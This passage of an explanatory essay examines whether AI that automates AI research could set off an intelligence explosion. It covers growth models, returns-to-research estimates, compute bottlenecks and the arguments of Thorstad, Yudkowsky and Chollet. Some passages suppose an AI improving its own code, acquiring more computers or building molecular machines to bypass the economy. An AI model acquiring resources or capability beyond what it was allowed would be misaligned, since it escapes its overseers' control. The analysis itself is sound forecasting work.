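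One reason is that even the best possible program for a given chip can do only so much, and neural networks or the available training data may impose a lower ceiling. Growth slows near the ceiling, as a population's growth does when food runs out. The equation could still be accurate over a large range before that, perhaps most of the way up if the ceiling is a million times higher than the starting point.

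The other reason is that improvements take time to feed back. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling in speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. But a factory needs time to make new chips, however fast their designers think. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and proves that growth can reach infinity only if this time shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

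A fixed generation time still allows very fast growth. Suppose a new version takes three months to build, and its level is the previous version's level plus the square of that level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after 15 months. If improvements fed back continuously, the same rule would reach infinity after three months. The delay keeps the level finite, but growth this fast might still give people little reassurance in practice.

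Ord thinks growth would more plausibly go through several phases. At first, AI would shorten the generation time, so growth would accelerate. Once the generation time couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle at a high but steady percentage rate, and later it would level off near a ceiling. The 1970 prediction could come true without infinite growth, but only if the accelerating phase lasted long enough for a machine to get from average ability to far beyond genius.

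Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task, the average time between its mistakes is infinite. A model that never failed at the kinds of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it could still lack creativity or be slow to learn something new.

### What a million average people would add

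Another limit of the model matters more for common sense. When A measures efficiency, a higher A gives more copies of the same mind, not a better mind, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". Setting R = A means assuming that each copy can already do AI research. That assumption isn't justified for the 1970 prediction, because its machine starts with the abilities of an average person.

Let *s* be the research one copy does, as a fraction of what a skilled researcher does. Total research effort is then *s* times the number of copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person a working day. If expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than present ones, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about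 20 million researchers, with an uncertainty range of 2 million to 200 million. But if *s* were only a hundred-thousandth, 20 million copies would add the equivalent of 200 researchers to the thousands the leading companies already employ.

Even this may be generous, because in some work more people can't make up for a lack of ability. A million people who can't follow a proof won't find the mistake in it by voting. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

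One reply is that the copies could study. Hall calculated that a machine thinking a thousand times as fast as a person could read an average book in one second and complete a college course, including the homework, in ten minutes. If a person takes ten years to become an expert, the machine would take less than four days. Only one copy would have to succeed, because its owner could then replace the others with copies of the expert. On this view, *s* might start near zero and reach 1 within a week.

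This reply works only if an average mind can learn the skill given enough time. Hall noted that many people feel they could learn anything if they had long enough, but that plenty of others hit a wall in mathematics or programming. He estimated that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and suggested that a fast machine with an IQ of 100 might just get a lot of work done, while one with an IQ of 140 might improve itself rapidly.

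Hall's figure is probably too high. Only about four people in a thousand have an IQ of 140 or more, but Hall estimates that about ten in a thousand become scientists or engineers. Most scientists and engineers must therefore score below 140. Lack of interest, money or opportunity also keeps many capable people out of research. The necessary level may be closer to the average than Hall thought, and a machine that never gets bored or tired might get further than most people with the same ability. But practice at research includes running experiments, and thinking faster doesn't make those finish much sooner.

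A million copies would also share the same blind spots. Hall pointed out that new theories often come from people who disagree with their whole field, such as Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift. A single mind, however fast and long-lived, might become too set in its ways to do this. Copies that think alike also duplicate more work, which lowers λ in the model. With λ = 0.5, a million copies make progress only a thousand times as fast as one copy. Developers could reduce the problem by training copies on different material. Hall concluded that unlimited self-improvement would require a community of machines at the level of research scientists.

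### Estimates of the returns to research

If software has improved at a steady percentage rate, the ratio λ/β is easy to calculate in principle. A steady rate means that growth in research effort has exactly offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, so the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency (A) divided by the growth rate of research effort (R). For example, if software efficiency triples each year while research effort doubles, the ratio is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

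In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used historical estimates of this kind to argue that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden then built a more detailed model that includes how much automation would initially speed up research and how far software is from its limits. Both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, so they are not independent evidence.

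Later in 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the ratio for three areas of AI research. They measured research effort by the number of people who had published papers in each area. Their central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9, but the 90 per cent intervals were wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. The data are therefore consistent with either acceleration or a gradual slowdown in two of the three areas.

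Chan and colleagues averaged these results to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. They assumed that software improvements currently double training efficiency every 4.5 months. After full automation, each doubling would take about 76 per cent as long as the last, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

The value of λ here is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists normally expect less than twice as fast, since people duplicate work. One likely reason for the high value is that computing power was growing quickly in the same years, so the estimate attributes to researchers some results that depended on more chips. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make the ratio too high as well. Even if the ratio is right, the individual values affect the timing. With λ = 1 and the same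 ratio, β would be 0.72, and progress would take about 23 months to become ten times as fast.

Other errors could make the estimates too low. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main stage of training, such as better use of tools. They also treat progress as a way to get more researchers, when it might produce better ones.

Some economists and METR researchers arrived at a lower figure by a simpler route. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, assumed that the efficiency of algorithms triples each year. They counted computing power for experiments as part of research effort, along with people, and estimated that this effort also triples each year. The ratio is then 1, exactly on the boundary. It moves a long way if either growth rate changes, and the published estimates of efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues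 list disagree widely:

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | Ratio, if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small training runs) | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold (the largest training runs) | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (main stage of training) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all stages) | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all stages, a later estimate) | 2.1 |

The present evidence isn't enough to determine whether the ratio is above 1. Companies could narrow the range of estimates by publishing how much they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, which is one of Cunningham and colleagues' main requests.

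### How strong the feedback is now

The estimates above are about what would happen after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues also tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The calculation has three parts:

1. A 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1 per cent more efficient. This is the ratio of 1 from the estimate above.
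2. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. For progress to accelerate by itself, those 0.065 points must add more than 1 per cent to research effort. One whole point must therefore add more than about 15 per cent.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9 per cent per point, compounded over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff were probably too optimistic. At 15 per cent per point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

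The feedback therefore seems to have been too weak, on average, over this period. But each point is probably worth more now than it was in early 2025, because an AI that can complete a whole task saves much more time than one that needs constant correction. The recent value could be above the threshold even if the average is below it, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

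Their model also separates the narrow ability to improve algorithms from the broad abilities that most other work requires, and only the narrow ability is part of the feedback loop. A system could therefore keep getting better at speeding up its own training while remaining poor at understanding what a customer wants. In that case, common sense would not cause the acceleration and might not result from it.

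A loop this narrow may soon run out of improvements. If a piece of code already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves the parts of training it is good at and then has to wait for progress on the others.

### A threshold without a level of intelligence

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences studied the same feedback as a question of stability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the number of people whom each patient infects in an epidemic:

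reproduction number = χ × a / σ

Here *a* is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the fraction of that increase that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how fast further progress gets harder. If *a* is 3 and σ is 2, the ratio *a*χ/σ is 0.75 when half the potential gain survives and 1.2 when four-fifths does. In the second case, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round, even though the AI is no more able than in the first.

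The threshold of 1 therefore doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. A company could cross it with a fairly limited AI and an efficient way to check and use its results, while another company with a better AI stayed below it. More money or researchers would speed up progress without changing the number in the basic model. The lack of a fixed intelligence threshold counts against the assumption, shared by the 1970 prediction and Hall's, that self-improvement takes off when a machine reaches a certain level of intelligence.

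An industry can also cross the threshold before any single company does. If two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.8, and each also passes on gains worth 0.3 to the other, the pair's reproduction number is 1.1.

Growth still takes time once the number is above 1. If the number is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to affect later research, a small gain can grow by at most 50 per cent every six months. Progress within one type of AI design also becomes harder as the design nears its limits, so the number eventually falls below 1 again. A new design could start another surge.

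Burtsev simulated several strengths of feedback, with one mark on the ability scale for broad competence and a higher one for superintelligence:

| Strength of feedback (*a*) | Years until broad competence | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the marks and the feedback strengths for illustration, and set the case without feedback so that broad competence arrives in 2050, roughly when surveyed experts expect it, so the results are not forecasts. In the table, the strongest feedback shortens the wait for broad competence by a factor of about five, and the wait from there to superintelligence by a factor of 160. Progress could therefore be slow up to human level and still be fast beyond it.

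### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect the sustained, accelerating growth that would quickly make AI orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks a claim this unusual needs exceptionally strong evidence. He compares it to a 1960 model in which the world's population would become infinite in 2026. The population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

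This is a good reason not to extend a curve indefinitely, but it is less of a problem for a surge that ends. The population model was roughly right for decades, and a surge of a few years could be enough to take a machine from average ability to superintelligence.

His second objection is that good ideas become harder to find after researchers have found the easy ones. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. Thorstad argues that machines would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem, not the researcher.

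The standard model already includes this difficulty as β, so we can't judge whether the objection is decisive without an estimate of λ. The figures for chips support acceleration. Chip capacity doubled about every two years, or roughly 21 times between 1971 and 2014. To keep this up, the industry had to increase its research effort eighteenfold, which is only about four doublings. The ratio of capacity doublings to effort doublings is therefore about 5, far above 1. Counting only researchers and not their equipment would lower the ratio, but the example shows that research productivity can fall steeply while returns stay high enough for an explosion. Chip progress didn't explode because chips couldn't do their own research. The figures for drugs look much worse, and nobody knows yet which field AI research will resemble.

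Thorstad also objects that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. For example, AlphaEvolve's faster kernel could shorten only a small part of Gemini's training. Machines also need energy, materials and factories, and nobody can make all of these thousands of times as productive overnight. The simple model doesn't account for these limits because it includes only software and research effort.

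His last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess and Go, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo, the usual rating of playing strength.

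Ord shows that the chess example depends on the choice of scale. Elo is logarithmic. Each 400 points multiply a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a program that gains points steadily improves its odds exponentially. The example therefore supports neither slow nor fast growth, because nobody has shown that odds measure intelligence better than points do. For self-improvement, the relevant measure is how much a gain in ability speeds up later research, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate.

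Thorstad concedes that falling research productivity may not prevent progress only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people now know. How much his objections weaken the 1970 prediction therefore depends on how far superintelligence is from present ability, and there is no agreed scale for measuring that distance.

### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the opposing case before most of these estimates existed. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what a mind gets back when it invests its thinking in improving itself. Like Turing, he uses uranium as an illustration. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Had the neutrons that come out immediately reached that figure without the delayed ones, it would have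 doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky distinguishes three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle.** Each gain in performance takes exponentially more work, so reinvestment brings almost nothing. For example, if 1,000 units of work produce a gain equal to their natural logarithm, the gain is 6.908. Adding that gain to the original work raises it only to 6.915.
- **Combustion.** AI speeds up the growth of the whole economy, which might double every few months, but no single system pulls far ahead.
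- **Explosion.** An AI improves its own program or gets more computers, becomes better at doing so, and passes human ability before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky favours the third, mainly because of human evolution. *Australopithecus* evolved into *Homo erectus*, which evolved into modern humans. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, the second step should have taken far longer than the first, perhaps ten times as long, but it did not. In the standard model, β would be low, since evolution made large gains without getting better at designing brains.

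This is real evidence against a fizzle, although Yudkowsky himself calls this short version "incredibly oversimplified". The time evolution took is a poor measure of the amount of selection involved, which also depends on population size and how strongly intelligence affected survival. A step that was easy for evolution could also be hard for an engineer, and the reverse. If Hanson is right that culture explains much of the human advantage, the later gains in brain design may have been smaller than their results suggest.

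Yudkowsky also argues that people have never been able to use their discoveries to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers all made later progress easier, but they didn't make the inventors' neurons any faster. An AI could use what it discovers to make its mind larger, faster or better organised, so its growth should be steeper than that of human civilisation. Unlike a nuclear chain reaction, it could also look for ways round an obstacle.

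An AI seems to have this extra source of growth, but the argument doesn't show how much it would add. That depends on λ and β, which researchers are still trying to measure, and on how much of the work has to happen outside the AI's mind. The evidence from evolution doesn't settle this either, because it covers only the rise from small-brained ancestors to the average human, and the machine in the 1970 prediction would start at the average human's level.

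## Computing power, experiments and other outside limits

A machine that could learn, manage its thinking and rewrite its own program would still need chips to run on and experiments to learn from. The last requirement of the 1970 prediction is that no such limit slows the machine down. François Chollet, who wrote Keras, a popular software library for neural networks, argued in a 2017 essay that outside limits rule out an intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which his institute published.

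### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands and eyes. Children who grow up in the wild can't learn to speak when they return to other people. People with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power. Building a superhuman AI will take a whole civilisation, with its books and computers, so Chollet thought such an AI could no more build its successor alone than one person could. If one part of the system began to improve itself, the other parts would become bottlenecks.

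Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but saw no reason to think it needs much. An AI might learn to use an octopus's body in three days. Feral children show that human brains rely on something that was always present as they evolved, much as the visual part of the brain needs light to develop, but they don't show that a designer couldn't build a mind without it. High IQs are also weak evidence, because all human brains have nearly the same size, speed and design. Similarly, the fact that even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that humans can't.

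Yudkowsky's main example was AlphaGo Zero, a successor to DeepMind's first Go program. Human players had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, and no one could have become a master without it. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that knowledge in three days by playing against itself. Yudkowsky also mentioned a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Like his comparison of four chimpanzees with one human, the game suggests that separate brains don't combine very well.

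Language models have since settled part of this dispute. Chollet was right that intelligence depends heavily on culture, since models get most of their ability from what people have written. But this dependence hardly slows a machine down, because developers can train it on the written record within months. A body matters less than he thought. Models without one write good programs and prove theorems, although their trouble with videos of solid objects suggests that text doesn't teach everything. Chollet's comparison with a single person fails because a company can run millions of copies of a model, which together are more like a society.

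AlphaGo Zero is a weaker example of rapid self-improvement than it looks. Like Eurisko in its war game, it could test its ideas on a computer, and it played millions of games in three days, but nobody can test most ideas about training a large neural network nearly as fast. Chollet's point about bottlenecks therefore still holds. Yudkowsky replied that clever agents find ways around bottlenecks, and that this is why the world economy didn't stop growing when some resource ran short centuries ago. But his reply doesn't establish how far agents can avoid them.

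### What faster thinking can't shorten

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, of which 80 go to thinking and programming and 20 to training runs that nobody can shorten. Faster thinking reduces only the 80 days:

| Speed of thinking | Thinking | Training runs | Whole project | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 days | 20 days | 100 days | 1 |
| 10 times | 8 days | 20 days | 28 days | 3.6 |
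| 100 times | 0.8 days | 20 days | 20.8 days | 4.8 |
| Infinite | 0 days | 20 days | 20 days | 5 |

If a fraction *f* of the work can't go any faster, the whole can never become more than 1/*f* times as fast. Programmers call this Amdahl's law.

Yudkowsky guessed that researchers who thought a thousand times as fast might make progress 50 times as fast. By this formula, the fixed part would have to be only about 2 per cent of the work. His guess was that high because he assumed the researchers would switch to smaller experiments that finish sooner, which means the fixed part isn't entirely fixed.

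Adding researchers doesn't shorten a series of experiments in which each depends on the result of the one before. Twelve such experiments lasting two weeks each take 24 weeks, however many researchers are available. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make this point in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), noting that even infinitely many copies of a brilliant researcher couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, although the standard growth model allows it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also treats this limit as a source of delay.

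Training itself may be the longest unavoidable wait. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that training a leading model takes about three months. Developers can shorten this by giving up some of the gain from better software. If an improvement halves the computing a model needs, they can train an equally good model in half the time instead of training a better one in the same time.

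This trade makes the delay fairly small if automation is gradual. Forethought's central guess is that software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining adds one more doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay is much larger if machines take over AI research suddenly while training runs still take 100 days. In one simple simulation, a rise that would have lasted 5 months then lasts 16, or 10 if training runs take 30 days.

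A complete rise to superintelligence in less than ten months is therefore unlikely unless training runs are already much shorter when it starts. The main exception is progress that needs no retraining, such as finding ways to run a finished model with less computing power, or building better tools like those the Darwin Gödel Machine added to its own code.

### How far thinking can replace computing power

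A fixed share of time is too rigid a model if researchers can use thought to save on experiments. Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. For research that uses computing power *K* and research labour *L* with equal weights, the usual formula is

output = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

Output here means the pace of progress. With an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. If computing power stays at 1, the formula becomes 2/(1 + 1/L), which approaches 2 as the number of researchers, L, grows but never reaches it. With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, so a hundred times as many researchers make progress ten times as fast.

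| Elasticity | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Pace with a million times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 250,000 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between AI researchers and computing power is below 1, adding researchers without more computing power can speed up progress only to a certain limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives estimates of about 0.45 to 0.87 for labour and machinery in the rest of the economy, which imply limits between roughly 2 and 100 times the present pace. Epoch AI had used a figure of 0.7 from American manufacturing to argue that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would soon stall.

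An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling but doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the weights on labour and computing also matter. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies goes on computing. If labour therefore has a weight of one-third, a hundred times as many researchers make progress 4.6 times as fast, compared with ten times if the weights were equal. The returns to research, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate, also fall to a third of their earlier value, so Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate drops from 1.9 to about 0.6.

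### Two estimates from the same companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI research directly. They collected figures on staff, pay and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on prices. When pay rises relative to the cost of computing, a company that can easily replace employees with computing will buy much more computing per employee. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, doubling relative pay makes the company use four times as much computing per employee. If it is 0, the company uses the same amount of computing per employee whatever the prices are.

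The first version of the calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that thinking can replace computing power very easily. The second gave −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

The first version measures the input as raw computing power, which became far cheaper relative to pay, and companies bought far more of it. The second measures it as experiments close in size to a company's largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that the price of such an experiment rose more than pay did, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing, as one would expect if their researchers couldn't do without large experiments.

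Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, which is a particular problem for the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computing that year for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would have little effect on the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

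The first estimate fell to 0.89, low enough to imply a ceiling again, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing another way. In a later paper, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill want to replace this kind of statistical analysis with experiments. One would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. Another would test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A third would measure how much software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion is less likely. The main obstacle is cost, since only a few companies can afford to repeat the largest training runs.

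Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions. A company could vary the amount of AI labour a team receives, which is easier than hiring and moving people. It could also ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The managers' answers would probably not be precise enough. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 33 per cent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 41 per cent if it is 1, and no manager could tell these apart. With a hundred times as many researchers, progress would be twice as fast in the first case and ten times as fast in the second. Estimates from other industries have the same problem because, according to Forethought, the ratio of labour to capital in those industries often varies only about twofold. An informative experiment would need to give some teams far more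 AI labour than others, which companies can now do.

### Getting more from each experiment

People who expect an intelligence explosion accept that experiments are necessary, but they think AI researchers could get far more out of the same chips by running smaller experiments, choosing them better and making the code more efficient.

Their strongest argument is about efficiency. If better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach a certain level of ability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level on the same chips. Forethought therefore argues that the number of experiments can grow even if the number of chips doesn't. Sceptics can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that their number stays the same because the largest runs use the efficiency gains too. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much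 faster than the total supply of computing, so the world can run far fewer of these experiments than ten years ago, yet progress hasn't slowed down.

That reply shows that research can manage with fewer large experiments, but not that it can do without them. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the advances that help most in large models also take the most computing to find and confirm. The transformer fits this pattern, so small experiments may miss the few improvements that matter most.

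Choosing experiments well takes judgement, and current AI agents don't have much of it. *MLS-Bench* (2026) tested this on five tasks in training language models. Agents normally got three full training runs of a model with 345 million parameters. In a variation, they could divide the computing for the first two runs among experiments of any size. Their results generally got worse with this extra freedom. A better AI might do much better. In a survey of eight AI researchers cited by Forethought, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

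Forethought thinks a ceiling below ten times the present pace is implausible, and that the elasticity most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing in less than a year. These numbers are guesses, informed by conversations with AI researchers, but the argument behind them is reasonable. AI researchers routinely test designs on much smaller models, whereas a washing-machine factory can't test a design by building a machine a thousandth of the size.

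### Work that only people can do

Computing power may not be the only input that AI can't replace. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do so far, and sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour makes research only about six times as productive as it would be with people alone. If AI can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times.

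In this model, an explosion requires both that AI take over the remaining tasks fast enough and that each chip do more and more research on the tasks AI already does. Progress on one can't make up for a lack of progress on the other. On recent trends, AI is probably taking over tasks fast enough, but its efficiency gains are very close to the minimum needed. Each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, and anything below 2 would be too little.

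Both requirements held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. Tadepalli points out that this isn't a probability, because the data are too poor and come from the past. The model also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, and including it would probably make an explosion less likely.

### The loop through chips and data centres

All these calculations hold computing power fixed, but AI companies keep buying more. Better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, and AI can also help design the chips and run the factories that make them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Even with an elasticity of 0.5, this growth would raise the ceiling from 2 times the present pace to 6.6 times after one year and nearly 22 times after two. But much of the present pace already depends on that growth, and training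 runs are growing too. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI made the chip supply grow faster than it does now.

This longer loop makes an explosion more likely because its strength adds to that of the other loops. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates by itself if the loops' combined strength exceeds 1. For example, a software loop with a strength of 0.7 would not be enough on its own, but it would be if the loops through money, data and chips added another 0.4.

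*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates loops of this kind across the economy. In the model, growth became infinite within six years when AI did all software research and only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks didn't change this result if AI took over tasks quickly enough. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed economic research on the subject, conclude that machines that could produce everything, including more machines, would dramatically raise economic growth, but that automating research might not do so by itself.

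The longer loop is also slower. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that loops outside software might take 5 to 20 years, compared with a few months for software. Companies have to build chip factories, power stations and data centres, and other people can block these projects. Local opposition got at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

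Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could do without most of the economy by designing proteins and then molecular machines that build whatever it needs. Programs have since become good at designing proteins, but people still have to make and test the proteins in laboratories. A much better designer would need fewer tests, but probably still some.

### Stopped, delayed or capped

Whether outside limits would prevent an explosion depends mainly on the elasticity. At 0.5, software research could never go more than twice as fast as now on the same chips, so there would be no explosion until the supply of chips grew much faster. At 0.83, the ceiling would be 32 times the present pace. A year at that pace would produce about three decades of progress at today's rate, or less if ideas became harder to find. At 1 or above, there would be no such ceiling, and if the returns to research were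 high enough, experiments and training runs would mainly delay an explosion.

A delayed and capped rise seems the most likely of these three outcomes, though the evidence doesn't exclude any of them. Clearly, AI researchers can save a great deal of computing by thinking, but can't yet do without large experiments. A cap also isn't much protection if it is high. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points out that every feedback loop eventually meets a limit, and gives the example of an invasive species that spreads until it covers all the available territory, but a limit that high does little to protect the native species.

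The limits are hardest on the machine in the 1970 prediction, because it has only the computer it started with. It can't wait for the chip industry to grow, and every experiment it runs takes computing power away from its own thinking. It would also have to retrain itself on that computer, perhaps many times. It might still improve a great deal, but it could go from average to genius in a few months only if the improvements needed very few experiments and almost no retraining.
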